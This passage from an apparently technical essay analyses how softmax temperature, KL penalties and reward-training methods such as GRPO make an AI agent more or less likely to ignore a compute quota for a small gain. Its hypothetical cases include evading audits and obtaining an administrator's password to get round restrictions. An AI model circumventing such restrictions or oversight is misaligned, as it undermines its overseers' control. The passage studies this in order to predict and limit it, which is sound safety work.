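Multiplying every payoff by four has the same effect on choices as dividing the cost of information by four. The person processes more information because more is at stake, so their choices respond more strongly to differences in payoff. In Sims's version, the person has a fixed capacity for processing information. The best use of that capacity is the same whether the payoffs are in pennies or dollars, so multiplying payoffs by four leaves choices unchanged and raises the implied temperature fourfold.

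### Search as the source of softness

Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, apply similar mathematics to artificial agents that have too many options to evaluate. A perfectly rational agent would have to check every option. Their bounded agent draws candidates at random from a distribution that represents its prior knowledge. It accepts a candidate with utility $U$ with probability

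$$\exp\!\big((U-U^*)/\tau\big),$$

where $U^*$ is a target, usually the highest utility attainable, and otherwise moves on to another candidate. If the draws are independent, the accepted action follows the KL-penalized formula exactly, with the prior distribution as the reference policy.

In a simulation with a million options, the number of options the agent inspected rose roughly in proportion to $1/\tau$, while each increase in effort improved the result by less than the last. The number of options didn't affect performance as long as the proportion of good ones stayed the same.

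The computing agent shows what sharper choice costs. Suppose one candidate in a thousand ignores the quota and the target is 0.991:

| Temperature τ | Average candidates inspected | Probability of ignoring the quota |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.01 | 0.101% |
| 0.01 | 1.1 | 0.111% |
| 0.001 | 2.7 | 0.27% |
| 0.0001 | 957 | 96% |

If only one candidate in a million ignored the quota, the agent would need about 957,000 candidates to reach the same 96%. Rarity gives only logarithmic protection under a KL penalty, but an agent that has to find the action by drawing candidates would also need a thousand times as many. This is a substantial obstacle when each evaluation takes a lot of time or compute, but a small one when evaluations take little of either or the agent has a better way to search.

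### Quantal response equilibrium

The payoff from an action often depends on what other people do, and they may be choosing noisily too. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, extended quantal response to this situation. In a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), each player's choice probabilities are a quantal response to expected payoffs, and those expected payoffs are correct given the other players' probabilities. In the logit version, player $i$ chooses action $j$ with probability

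$$p_{ij}=\frac{\exp(\lambda\,u_{ij}(p))}{\sum_k \exp(\lambda\,u_{ik}(p))},$$

where $u_{ij}(p)$ is the action's expected payoff when everyone plays according to $p$. The probabilities appear on both sides, so the equations for all the players have to hold together.

When $\lambda$ is zero, everyone chooses uniformly at random. As $\lambda$ grows without limit, the equilibria approach Nash equilibria, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. McKelvey and Palfrey also proved that in almost every game the logit version selects one Nash equilibrium. At ordinary levels of noise, the two kinds of equilibrium can still be far apart, because each player reacts to the others' errors. For some payoffs in the traveler's dilemma, a game in which players gain by slightly undercutting each other's claims, the Nash equilibrium is for everyone to make the lowest allowed claim, while the logit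 equilibrium puts almost all the probability on claims near the highest allowed.

Consider an overseer who can audit the computing agent's jobs. Ignoring the quota earns the agent $g$ if there is no audit and costs it 0.1 if there is one. An audit costs the overseer 0.05 and is worth 0.1 if it catches a violation. With $x$ as the probability of a violation and $a$ as the probability of an audit, the equilibrium conditions are

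$$\log\frac{x}{1-x}=\lambda\,[\,g(1-a)-0.1a\,],\qquad \log\frac{a}{1-a}=\lambda\,[\,0.1x-0.05\,].$$

At $g=0.1$, the overseer audits 50% of jobs and the agent violates the quota 50% of the time, whatever the value of $\lambda$. When $g$ rises to 0.3, the overseer audits 75% of jobs in the Nash equilibrium, which makes the agent indifferent again, and the agent still violates the quota half the time. With $\lambda=10$, the overseer audits only 55% of jobs and the violation rate rises to 69%. For exact maximizers, then, a larger gain changes how often the overseer audits but not how often the agent violates the quota. The agent's choice jumps suddenly only if the restriction doesn't respond to what the agent does.

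### Precision and experience

Economists call the rise in violations an own-payoff effect, and it appears in experiments with people. Jack Ochs had subjects play a game in which the first player earns 4 if both choose their first action and 1 if both choose their second. The second player earns 1 if the choices differ. In the Nash equilibrium, the first player chooses each action half the time, and the second chooses the first action 20% of the time.

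McKelvey and Palfrey fitted QRE to these data and to other earlier experiments, and Turocy (2016), in *Doing statistical game theory*, reproduced their estimates of $\lambda$ for the Ochs game. Turocy also tried a quicker method, which calculates payoffs from the observed frequencies without solving for an equilibrium:

| Periods | First player's first action | Second player's first action | λ, equilibrium method | λ, quicker method |
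|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 52.7% | 36.6% | 1.85 | 1.01 |
| 17–32 | 57.3% | 39.3% | 1.57 | 1.52 |
| 33–48 | 61.0% | 30.2% | 3.31 | 3.34 |
| 49–52 | 45.5% | 28.5% | effectively infinite | 0 |

The equilibrium estimates suggest that people become more precise with experience, as economists would expect if noise comes from inexperience. *Endogenous Barriers to Learning* (2023) describes the general view that players assess their actions more accurately over time, so precision should rise as long as play settles down and nothing limits learning.

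The last row only weakly supports that view. In those four periods, each player chose the less profitable action more often, given how the other was playing, so the quicker method estimated no sensitivity to payoffs. The equilibrium method estimated perfect precision because the Nash equilibrium was the closest outcome to the data that the model allows. *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation* (Bland and Turocy, 2024) shows that the two methods differ systematically and that the difference can be extreme in games whose equilibrium involves randomizing. Without the last row, the evidence for learning is a dip followed by a rise.

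Estimates also varied between games. McKelvey and Palfrey converted all payoffs into 1982 cents and estimated a $\lambda$ of about 1.3 for a game studied by Barry O'Neill, but about 0.25 for one studied by Amnon Rapoport and Richard Boebel. People in the second experiment behaved as if their temperature, $1/\lambda$ in cents, was about five times as high.

### What happened when payoffs quadrupled

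If people have a fixed temperature in units of money, they should choose the option with the higher expected payoff more often when the stakes rise. Richard McKelvey, Thomas Palfrey and Roberto Weber tested this in 2000, in *The effects of payoff magnitude and heterogeneity on behavior in 2 × 2 games with unique mixed strategy equilibria*. They ran eight sessions with 12 subjects each, and every subject played two different games, 50 times each, for a total of 9,600 choices.

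The four games resembled Ochs's. In game A, the first player earned 9 or 1 for matching and the second player earned 1 when the choices differed. The other games changed some of the payoffs:

| Game | Change from game A | Estimated λ |
|---|---|---|
| A | none | 5.38 |
| B | second player's payoffs multiplied by four | 0.75 |
| C | both players' payoffs multiplied by four | 1.97 |
| D | first player's 9 reduced to 4 | 7.33 |

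With $\lambda$ fixed at 5.38, logit QRE predicts that the first player will choose the first action 69% of the time in game A and 55% in game C, which is much closer to the Nash rate of 50%. The researchers tested four such predictions about payoff size, and none received statistically significant support. The estimates of $\lambda$ also showed no systematic trend over the 50 plays, so this experiment didn't confirm the apparent effect of experience in the Ochs data.

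Games A and C are the clearest comparison because they differ only in scale. If the temperature were fixed in money, $\lambda$ would be the same in both games. If people respond only to relative payoffs, $\lambda$ should fall to a quarter of 5.38, or 1.35. The estimate is 1.97, which is closer to 1.35 than to 5.38. Quadrupling the stakes made the subjects only about one and a half times as sensitive to a given proportional difference in payoffs.

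Other evidence points the same way. Mookherjee and Sopher (1997) cite earlier studies in which larger payoffs didn't significantly alter play, and suggest that the games were too complex rather than the rewards too small. Susan Laury and Charles Holt raised payoffs from several dollars to several hundred. According to Goeree and colleagues' 2005 paper, choices remained as variable as before, and a power version of Luce's ratio rule fitted them better than the logit rule. The power rule can be written as

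$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\lambda\log\frac{U_1}{U_2},$$

so only the ratio of the payoffs matters. Errors of 25 cents are unlikely in a decision about pennies and common in one about hundreds of dollars.

High stakes do sometimes change behavior. In centipede games, two players take turns deciding whether to end the game and take the larger share of a growing prize. Players who could win thousands of dollars ended the game earlier, though still later than the Nash equilibrium predicts. Some of the apparent insensitivity to stakes may come from measuring payoffs in money instead of utility. A person whose utility rises with the square root of money gets only twice the utility from a fourfold payoff. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002), in *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games*, found that QRE explained behavior in matching pennies games very well once they allowed for risk aversion.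 Their estimates of risk aversion were stable across games and close to those from auctions.

The results therefore undercut the idea that a single temperature carries over from small payoffs to large ones, though they don't show that stakes are irrelevant. Suppose engineers estimate a temperature of 0.1 for the computing agent on jobs worth 1, then give it jobs worth 1,000 on which ignoring the quota gains 1. If the temperature stays at 0.1, the agent will ignore the quota 99.995% of the time. If the temperature grows in proportion to the stakes, to 100, the figure will be 50.25%. The engineers can't tell from the small jobs alone which prediction is right.

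### Can the model fit anything?

Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, questioned what economists learn when QRE fits an experiment well. They proved that, without strong assumptions about the errors, the model can match any behavior in any single game where every action has positive probability, however many times people play it. This remains true if the errors average zero and are independent across actions, or if they average zero and have the same distribution for every action. Requiring both independence and identical distributions is enough to make the model testable, though other assumptions can too.

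A construction from Goeree and colleagues' 2005 paper shows how this works for the computing agent. Ignoring the quota still has a gain of 0.001 over complying, and the agent still takes whichever action looks better. Suppose it values ignoring the quota correctly, but overvalues complying by 0.002 on 99% of jobs and undervalues complying by 0.198 on the other 1%. These errors average zero, yet the agent complies on 99% of jobs. Different errors could produce any other compliance rate with the same gain.

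Goeree and colleagues responded by placing conditions directly on the choice probabilities. In a regular QRE, every action has positive probability, the probabilities vary smoothly with payoffs, raising an action's payoff makes it more likely, and better actions are more likely than worse ones. These conditions exclude the example above without requiring the logit formula or independent errors. Goeree and colleagues prove that the conditions hold if the errors have full support and their joint distribution stays the same whenever actions swap errors. *Empirical Equilibrium* (2018) treats regular QRE as a basis for all behavior in which better actions are more likely and every action has positive probability.

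In one version of the matching game, where the first player's largest payoff is 9, the conditions for regular QRE allow only a sixth of all possible combinations of choice frequencies. In Ochs's game they allow 15%. The first player must choose the first action at least half the time, and the second player must choose it between 20% and 50% of the time. The first three blocks of Ochs's data are inside that region. The last block is outside it because the first player chose the first action 45.5% of the time, though with only four periods this could be chance.

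In their 2018 primer, Goeree and colleagues call the critique irrelevant because economists nearly always assume independent and identically distributed errors. That goes too far, since Haile and colleagues had acknowledged that this assumption produces testable predictions, and they presented their theorem as a problem about testing rather than an objection to QRE itself. A good fit supports the model only to the extent that the assumptions about errors rule out other outcomes. The most informative tests estimate the errors in one game and use them to predict behavior in another. The payoff-magnitude experiment did not support this kind of prediction.

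### From people to artificial agents

The mathematical results also apply to AI systems that meet their assumptions. A system that compares noisy valuations, incurs a utility penalty for processing information or draws candidates from a prior will respond smoothly to small gains, even if it takes whichever action looks best. How smoothly it responds depends on the noise or the penalty, not on any reluctance to break the rule.

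A $\lambda$ estimated from students playing for cents can't be used to infer the temperature of a program whose reward is between 0 and 1. Learning over 50 plays also has no close counterpart in a model whose parameters stay fixed after training, unless the model can learn from the earlier plays in its context.

Independent errors are also less plausible for software. Copies of one model have the same parameters, so they can make the same mistake. If the model overestimates the benefit of ignoring a quota in a certain kind of job, every copy may do so each time. Averaging repeated valuations won't remove an error that is the same in all of them.

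The errors are also unlikely to be equally large for every action. An agent will usually have more experience of complying with a restriction than of circumventing it, so it will usually estimate the value of compliance more accurately. Suppose the usual way of complying is worth 0.990, a slightly slower way is worth 0.980, and circumvention is worth 0.950. The agent values the first two correctly, but its estimate for circumvention has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. It will circumvent the restriction 34% of the time and never choose the slower way of complying. This violates the condition that better actions are chosen more often, even though the agent's estimates are correct on average. Goeree and colleagues knew of no systematic evidence that people behave this way, but they were writing about people choosing among familiar options in a laboratory.

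Differences between players create a further difficulty. Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer (2008), in *Heterogeneous Quantal Response Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchies*, let $\lambda$ vary from person to person as a measure of skill, and found significant evidence of this variation in their experiments. An AI system might also be precise on some kinds of job and noisy on others. If its temperature is 0.0001 on half its jobs and 0.1 on the other half, it will ignore the quota for a gain of 0.001 about 75% of the time overall. A single softmax policy with a temperature of 0.0009 would do the same. But at a gain of 0.01, that policy would ignore the quota almost every time, while the actual system would do so only 76% of the time. Engineers who want to predict the response to a larger gain would have to measure the two kinds of job separately.

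## Reward training: how repeated updates amplify a small advantage

Developers usually determine the effective temperature of a model's decisions indirectly, by choosing a reward, an update method and a number of updates. A small gain affects the model's choices more the longer training lasts, provided that the model sometimes takes the circumventing action during training. Suppose the computing agent ignores its quota on 0.1% of jobs at the start of training.

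### Training time as inverse temperature

Policy gradient methods change a model's parameters in the direction that raises expected reward. The natural policy gradient, which Sham Kakade proposed in 2001, measures the size of a change by its effect on the policy's probabilities instead of on the parameters. *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient* (2026) gives the update for a softmax policy over a list of actions:

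$$\pi_{t+1}(a)=\frac{\pi_t(a)\exp(\eta\,Q_t(a))}{Z_t}.$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $Q_t(a)$ is the long-run value of action $a$ under the current policy, and $Z_t$ makes the probabilities add up to one. For a single choice about a quota the values stay fixed, so each update adds $\eta\Delta$ to the log-odds of ignoring it. After $t$ updates,

$$\log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}=\log\frac{\pi_0}{1-\pi_0}+\eta t\,\Delta.$$

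This is the log-odds equation of a KL-penalized policy with $\beta=1/(\eta t)$. The training objective has no KL penalty, and Dymetman notes that an objective with $\beta=0$ does not refer to the starting model. The starting policy matters only because training begins there and stops after finitely many updates.

With a step size of 1 and a gain of 0.001, the agent's log-odds start at −6.9 and rise by 0.001 per update. They reach zero, an even chance, after about 6,900 updates, and the agent reaches 99% after about 4,600 more. If the step size varies, the sum of the step sizes replaces $\eta t$, as the formula in *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) implies. A single extremely large step would turn the policy into an exact maximizer.

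Most tasks involve many decisions, so the value of an early action changes as training alters later behavior. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Müller and Cayci, 2024) proves that the equivalence still holds in the limit of very small updates, for problems with finitely many states and actions and discounted rewards. At time $t$ the policy maximizes expected reward minus $1/t$ times its KL divergence from the starting policy, weighting each state by how often the new policy visits it. If several policies tie for best, training converges to the one closest to the starting policy. The agent therefore stays about as likely to follow a restriction as it was before training, if following it doesn't reduce reward.

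Stopping early keeps a policy soft only toward gains that are small relative to the amount of training. After 1,000 updates, the agent ignores its quota on 0.27% of jobs, but it would almost always take an action with the same starting rate and a gain of 0.02.

Adding an explicit KL penalty puts a floor under the effective temperature. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models training as a repeated choice between good and bad answers, and shows that the penalty pulls the log-odds $\ell$ back toward their reference value $\ell_0$ at the rate $\beta(\ell-\ell_0)$. Combining this pull with the natural gradient's push gives

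$$\ell_t=\ell_0+\frac{\Delta}{\beta}\left(1-e^{-\beta\eta t}\right).$$

| Updates | Ignores the quota, no penalty | KL coefficient with the same effect | Ignores the quota, penalty with β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.111% | 0.01 | 0.110% |
| 1,000 | 0.27% | 0.001 | 0.19% |
| 6,900 | 50% | 0.00014 | 0.27% |
| 10,000 | 96% | 0.0001 | 0.27% |

The KL penalty makes almost no difference in the first few hundred updates, because the policy hasn't trained long enough to put nearly all its probability on the option with the higher reward. After several thousand updates, only the penalty keeps it from doing so.

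### Plain gradient ascent

A simpler method adjusts the logits, the scores whose exponentials give the softmax probabilities, directly along the gradient of expected reward. Each logit then changes at a rate equal to the action's probability times its advantage, which is the action's reward minus the policy's current average reward. With two actions, the log-odds of ignoring the quota rise at the rate

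$$\frac{d\ell}{dt}=2p(1-p)\,\Delta.$$

When the agent ignores the quota 0.1% of the time, this is only about 0.2% of the gain. Writing $L$ for the starting log-odds against circumvention, the time to reach an even chance is

$$\frac{1}{2\Delta}\left(2L+e^{L}-e^{-L}\right).$$

With $L=6.9$ and $\Delta=0.001$, that comes to about 506,000 units of time. The natural gradient would reach a rate of 50% after 6,900 units. In that time, the plain method raises the rate from 0.100% to 0.101%.

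Developers tune the step size for each method, so comparing the raw totals is not fair. How the totals depend on rarity matters more. If the starting model ignored the quota once in 10,000 jobs instead of once in 1,000, the natural gradient would need a third more updates, while the plain gradient would need ten times as many. Rarity in the starting model therefore gives much weaker protection under the natural gradient than under the plain gradient.

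Neither calculation describes large language models exactly. Their actions share parameters, so an update that favors one way around a restriction can also make other ways more likely, including some that were never sampled in training. Training also estimates rewards from samples, and when jobs can only succeed or fail, chance can shift the log-odds in either direction by more than a gain of 0.001 does.

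### Collapse onto a few outcomes

The plain-gradient rate is a special case of a theorem in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, which Abhijeet Sinha, Sundari Elango and Dianbo Liu presented at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. For any two outcomes $i$ and $j$ with advantages $a_i$ and $a_j$,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i a_i-p_j a_j.$$

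An outcome's probability multiplies its learning signal. Common outcomes therefore get larger updates, which make them even more common. Sinha and colleagues conclude that any policy trained on expected return must collapse onto a few outcomes, regardless of the exploration strategy, entropy bonus, KL penalty or optimization algorithm.

Plain gradient ascent does have this feedback loop, which can even outweigh a small gain. Suppose the computing agent ignores its quota on 0.1% of jobs, complies on 89.9%, and does something useless that earns no reward on the other 10%. Both useful actions have an advantage of about 0.1, but complying is 899 times as common, so its signal is 0.089, compared with 0.0001 for ignoring the quota. The log-odds of ignoring the quota therefore fall at first, even though ignoring it earns more.

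The loop can also occur between two equally good answers if a third is worse. The ratio of the more common good answer to the other grows without limit, but only about as fast as the square root of training time. If all the answers are equally good, every advantage is zero and the probabilities don't change.

The collapse depends on the optimization algorithm, because the natural policy gradient has no such loop. It adds the same amount to an action's log-odds no matter how rare the action is, and it preserves the ratio between the probabilities of two equally rewarded answers.

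The claim about KL penalties fails too. Sinha and colleagues say that their equation holds regardless of KL regularization "as long as the objective remains expected return", but adding a KL penalty changes the objective. With the penalty, the plain-gradient rate for two actions becomes

$$\frac{d\ell}{dt}=2p(1-p)\big[\Delta-\beta(\ell-\ell_0)\big],$$

which reaches zero at $\ell_0+\Delta/\beta$, the closed-form KL optimum. With $\beta=0.1$, the computing agent stops at 0.101% and never collapses onto ignoring its quota. Later in the paper, the three researchers write that KL and entropy terms oppose collapse and soften it, which is correct, though a very small $\beta$ softens it very little.

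Their experiments do show that training in practice often settles on a narrow set of outcomes despite a regularizer. In one experiment, two outcomes in a grid had equal rewards, but 35 paths led to the first and 7 to the second. GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, reached the first almost 100% of the time, even with an entropy bonus. A bonus that treats every path alike would explain a share of only 83% (35 of 42 paths), so something else raised it further.

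In another experiment, the researchers trained a language model, Gemma-3 4B, to propose hypotheses that fit some observations, with a KL penalty toward the pretrained model. With GRPO, the model found 16%, 32% and 10% of the valid hypotheses on three kinds of problem. With their correction, which divides each reward by the outcome's frequency, it found 44%, 90% and 61%. Part of the gap may come from the pretrained model, because a KL penalty preserves its preferences.

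### Dividing by the spread of rewards

DeepSeek developed GRPO, or group relative policy optimization, while training a mathematics model. For each prompt the model produces a group of responses, and the algorithm scores each one against the rest of its group:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ is the group's mean reward and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. Suppose that a group contains eight attempts at a job and that the reward for each is its estimated chance of success. One attempt ignores the quota and scores 0.991, while seven comply and score 0.990. The mean is 0.990125 and the standard deviation is 0.00033. The attempt that ignored the quota therefore has an advantage of $\sqrt7$, or about 2.65, and each of the others has −0.38.

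A gain of one millionth would give the same numbers, because the numerator and the denominator shrink with $\Delta$. If all eight rewards are equal, the advantages are zero and the reward has no effect on the model, as *ExTra* (2026) proves. So the direction and size of the update depend only on the sign of the gain, like an exact maximizer's choice, though the policy still moves in steps.

According to *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), GRPO includes a small constant to stabilize the standard deviation. This constant reduces the advantage from a very small gain. If the constant is one millionth, a gain of one millionth yields an advantage of 0.66 instead of 2.65.

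Dividing by such a small number makes training much faster. With plain updates of step size 1 and groups of eight, the computing agent would need about 190 updates on average to reach a 50% chance of ignoring its quota. Without the division, it would need about 580,000.

The division also weakens a KL penalty that developers add separately to the training loss. In this example, GRPO behaves as if the gain were between 1.9 and 2.6, regardless of its actual size. A coefficient of 0.1 should limit the agent to ignoring the quota on 0.101% of jobs, but the penalty balances the reward only after the log-odds have risen by about 26, when the agent ignores the quota on practically every job.

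The effect is much weaker when the reward is 1 for a finished job and 0 for a failed one. If 99% of jobs succeed, all eight attempts succeed in 92% of groups, and those groups provide no learning signal. Most of the others contain one failure, which gives a standard deviation of 0.33. Dividing by it triples the update, so a gain of 0.001 counts as roughly 0.003. Small gains are therefore most dangerous under GRPO when the reward measures them directly, as with a speed bonus or a reward model's score.

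Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right", keeps the subtraction and drops the division. The advantage in the first example becomes 0.000875, again proportional to the gain. Its developers dropped the division for a different reason. It gives extra weight to questions the model almost always or almost never gets right.

Bay and Yearick (2026) work out in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that the extra weight in large groups is $1/\sqrt{s(1-s)}$, where $s$ is the model's success rate on the question. This weight is 2 at a success rate of 50% and about 10 at 99%. On a set of 215,608 mathematics problems, they calculate that the division raises extreme questions' share of the training signal from 13.9% to 24.7%.

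Dividing by the standard deviation amplifies tiny gains, but it also helps a model learn from rare successes. In a simulation with 6,000 prompts, Bay and Yearick found that GRPO made progress on the hardest prompts while Dr. GRPO, which omits this step, stalled. Omitting it also doesn't fully restore the scale of the gains, because optimizers in the Adam family divide each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradients. Those gradients come from all the prompts in training, however, so a gain of 0.001 on one prompt stays small next to larger gains on others.

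### KL coefficients in published training runs

Published recipes mostly use a small KL coefficient or none. *PrAg-PO* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes dropping the KL penalty as common practice. It reports that three GRPO variants, DAPO, Dr. GRPO and GSPO, all drop it on the grounds that it keeps the model too close to its reference.

*Aryabhata 2* (2026), on a model for science and mathematics problems, gives the more mundane reason that the team's two graphics processors didn't have enough memory for a second model. The report on the open model *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) says that different domains benefit from different strengths of the KL penalty. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) and *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) list the settings for their experiments. *ARMOR* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites the figure for DeepSeek-R1,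 the reasoning model that popularized this kind of training.

| Model or method | KL coefficient |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.001 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | varies by domain; weak or zero for mathematics |
| DAPO, Dr. GRPO and GSPO | 0 |
| Aryabhata 2 | 0 |
| *Flexible Entropy Control* | 0 |
| *Target Policy Optimization*, GRPO trained from scratch | 0.04, measured from the policy that produced the samples |
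| *Target Policy Optimization*, school mathematics problems | 0.001 |

Even with a KL coefficient of zero, training stops after finitely many updates, so the model doesn't become an exact maximizer. GRPO and similar algorithms also clip each update, which removes the incentive to change a response's probability by more than a set proportion in one round but doesn't limit the total change over many rounds. If each round can raise the probability of ignoring a quota by 20%, about 35 rounds can take it from 0.1% to above 50%.

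A penalty with a positive coefficient can stabilize training without keeping the agent close to its initial policy. In the from-scratch runs of *Target Policy Optimization*, the penalty applies to divergence from the most recent policy, not from a fixed reference. Maximizing reward minus $\beta$ times that divergence is the same as taking a natural gradient step of size $1/\beta$. If $\beta=0.04$ and each update reaches its optimum, it would take about 276 rounds for the computing agent's probability of ignoring its quota to reach 50%.

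Periodically replacing the reference policy has a similar effect. Huang, Wu and colleagues reset it to the current policy, a practice they trace to DeepSeek-R1. After each reset, training to convergence can raise the log-odds by another $\Delta/\beta$. If $\Delta$ and $\beta$ are both 0.001, seven such phases would raise the agent's probability of choosing the higher-reward option from 0.1% to slightly above 50%.

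Huang, Wu and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model until its score on held-out competition problems peaked, then continued training with several KL coefficients, using the peak model as the reference. Without a penalty, the score soon fell while the training reward kept rising. Coefficients of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 only delayed the fall. A coefficient of 1 prevented it, but the model stopped improving. A developer may therefore find no single coefficient that protects against small gains and still lets the model improve.

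### Measured loss of entropy

If training lowers the effective temperature, a model's choices should become less varied. Researchers usually measure this variety by the average entropy of the model's next-token distribution. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that this entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps in one run training an agent to search for information. In nats, these values correspond to two-way choices split about 95 to 5 and 99 to 1. Lowering a softmax policy's temperature by 30% would produce the same change.

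*Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) shows that many policy gradient algorithms reduce entropy as they train, and that incidental factors such as numerical precision considerably affect entropy. Models trained with the paper's methods for preserving entropy performed better at the end of training and remained easier to train on new tasks.

*ENVS* (2026), a paper on agents that operate graphical interfaces, recounts an explanation by Cui and colleagues from 2025. For the natural gradient in its continuous form, entropy $H$ changes at the rate

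$$\frac{dH}{dt}=-\mathrm{Cov}\big(\log\pi(a),\,A(a)\big),$$

where $A(a)$ is the advantage of action $a$. Entropy falls when the actions a model already favors are also the ones that earn more. Cui and colleagues found this covariance to be positive throughout training with four common algorithms, GRPO among them. *ENVS* adds a comparison on 54 situations that the agents had not trained on. An agent trained with a reinforcement learning method called ARPO varied its actions less than the untrained model did.

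For a rare circumventing action, though, the covariance has the opposite sign. The computing agent usually complies, but complying earns slightly less, so training first raises the entropy of the choice between the two actions. Entropy rises from 0.008 when the agent circumvents 0.1% of the time to 0.69 when it circumvents half the time, and falls only after that. A developer watching for a drop in entropy would miss the change during the first 6,900 updates. Entropy is usually averaged over every token, so the average could also fall steadily while this one choice became more random.

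Entropy is also an unreliable guide to performance, since a low-entropy policy can perform well if it has settled on responses that work. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compares several methods of controlling entropy and finds that ranking them by entropy doesn't match ranking them by accuracy. One method drove entropy almost to zero early in training, yet models of two sizes trained with it still solved 61% and 71% of a standard set of mathematics problems.

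### Collapse of strategies

Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, look for collapse in a model's approaches to a problem. They group the model's responses into strategies. Two responses share a strategy if training on one makes the other more likely and training on the remaining responses affects both similarly. On mathematics problems, these groups largely matched the solution methods that another model identified.

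Accuracy on competition problems improved for a while and then dropped abruptly under five training recipes, two of which penalized divergence. The researchers prove that, under certain conditions on step size and response length, training is very likely to concentrate nearly all probability on one strategy. They also argue that this concentration eventually destroys good accuracy across many problems, which requires several usable strategies. Their remedy, which prompts the model to try different methods and balances progress among them, raised accuracy by up to 13.4 percentage points over strong baselines.

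They prove that a fixed KL penalty can't prevent concentration once the reward gap between the two best strategies is large enough compared with $\beta$. For a strategy that starts at 0.1% to reach 99% at the closed-form optimum, the gap has to be about $11.5\beta$, so a gap of 0.001 is enough only if $\beta$ is below 0.00009.

The sudden loss of accuracy also doesn't fit a policy that is getting better at maximizing its reward, since such a policy would keep whatever solved the most problems. Some of what researchers call collapse is damage to the model's abilities, and they can't tell that damage from more exact maximization by falling diversity alone.

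### Retraining on one's own actions

In a method closely related to reward training, a developer trains a model to predict behavior, then asks it for the actions a successful agent would take. This method uses no gradient of the reward. Karwowski and Douglas (2025), in *Incoherence in goal-conditioned autoregressive models*, identify a flaw in such models, which choose each action as if their later choices would follow the original data instead of their own improved policy.

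In the paper's example, a runner picks between two trails. The ridge trail forks, and one branch leads to a certain win while the other ends in a chasm. Both branches of the forest trail lead to a win with probability 3/4. If people in the data chose at random, the ridge led to a win half the time, so the model, when asked for a win, takes the ridge with probability 0.4. But the model would always choose correctly at the fork, so the ridge is the better choice.

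Retraining the model on its own runs corrects this, because the new data reflect how it behaves. When actions have predictable consequences, Karwowski and Douglas prove that $n$ rounds have the same effect as dividing the temperature by $n$. In the mountain race, each round multiplies the weight of the forest trail by 3/4. The probability of taking the ridge rises from 0.40 after one round to 0.47 after two and 0.90 after ten.

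For the computing agent, each round multiplies the odds of ignoring the quota by 0.991/0.990. Reaching an even chance of ignoring it takes about 6,800 rounds, almost the same as the number of natural gradient updates. It would take more rounds if the benefit depended on two steps, such as obtaining an administrator's password and later using it. If the starting model used the password only 1% of the time, obtaining it would at first bring a hundredth of the full gain. That gain would grow as retraining made the model use the password more often, so slow early progress would be a poor guide to later rounds.

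When chance affects what happens between decisions, the equivalence with temperature is only approximate, because conditioning on success partly selects for good luck. In the paper's counterexample, one action has a probability of 41.0% under one procedure and 41.2% under the other. The experiments cover only toy problems, so how closely retrained language models follow the pattern remains untested.

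## Sampling temperature, best-of-n selection and tree search

After training, developers can still make a model's choices sharper or softer without changing its parameters. They can change how randomly it picks each token, generate several responses and keep the best one, or have it search through the consequences of possible actions before choosing one.

### Temperature on tokens

A language model samples its next token by the softmax formula, with its logits in place of utilities and the sampling temperature $T$ in place of $\tau$. At $T=1$, the model produces tokens with the probabilities it learned in training. Any other positive temperature divides the log-odds between two tokens by $T$. At $T=0$, called greedy decoding, the model always produces the most likely token.

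Suppose the computing agent chooses whether to ignore its quota with a single token, and ignores it 0.1% of the time at $T=1$. It then ignores the quota 3.1% of the time at $T=2$ and once in a million times at $T=0.5$. Under greedy decoding it never does, even if ignoring the quota would gain 0.5 in utility. Greedy decoding picks the most probable action, which has the highest utility only if training has made it so.

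For a model at its KL-penalized optimum, the log-odds of a one-token choice become

$$\frac{1}{T}\left(\log\frac{\pi_0}{1-\pi_0}+\frac{\Delta}{\beta}\right),$$

so a lower sampling temperature magnifies the starting preference along with the gain. With a starting rate of 0.1% and $\beta=0.001$, the two actions are equally likely at a gain of 0.0069, whatever the sampling temperature. Halving $T$ from 1 cuts the rate of ignoring the quota from 0.27% to 0.0007% when the gain is 0.001, but raises it from 75% to 90% when the gain is 0.008. Greedy decoding therefore jumps as abruptly as an exact maximizer, but at a gain of 0.0069 instead of zero.

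When an action takes several tokens, lowering the temperature can change which action is most likely. Suppose the agent's first token is "run" 30% of the time, "start" 30% and "force" 40%, where "run" and "start" begin scripts that comply with the quota and "force" begins one that ignores it. The agent complies 60% of the time at $T=1$. At $T=0.1$ it ignores the quota 90% of the time, and under greedy decoding it always does, because compliance is split between two wordings that are each less likely than "force".

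Applying softmax to whole responses would require much more computation than using token temperature, which doesn't involve summing over possible continuations. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) explains that drawing even one token from a KL-penalized policy over responses requires summing over every possible continuation, and the number of continuations grows exponentially with the remaining length.

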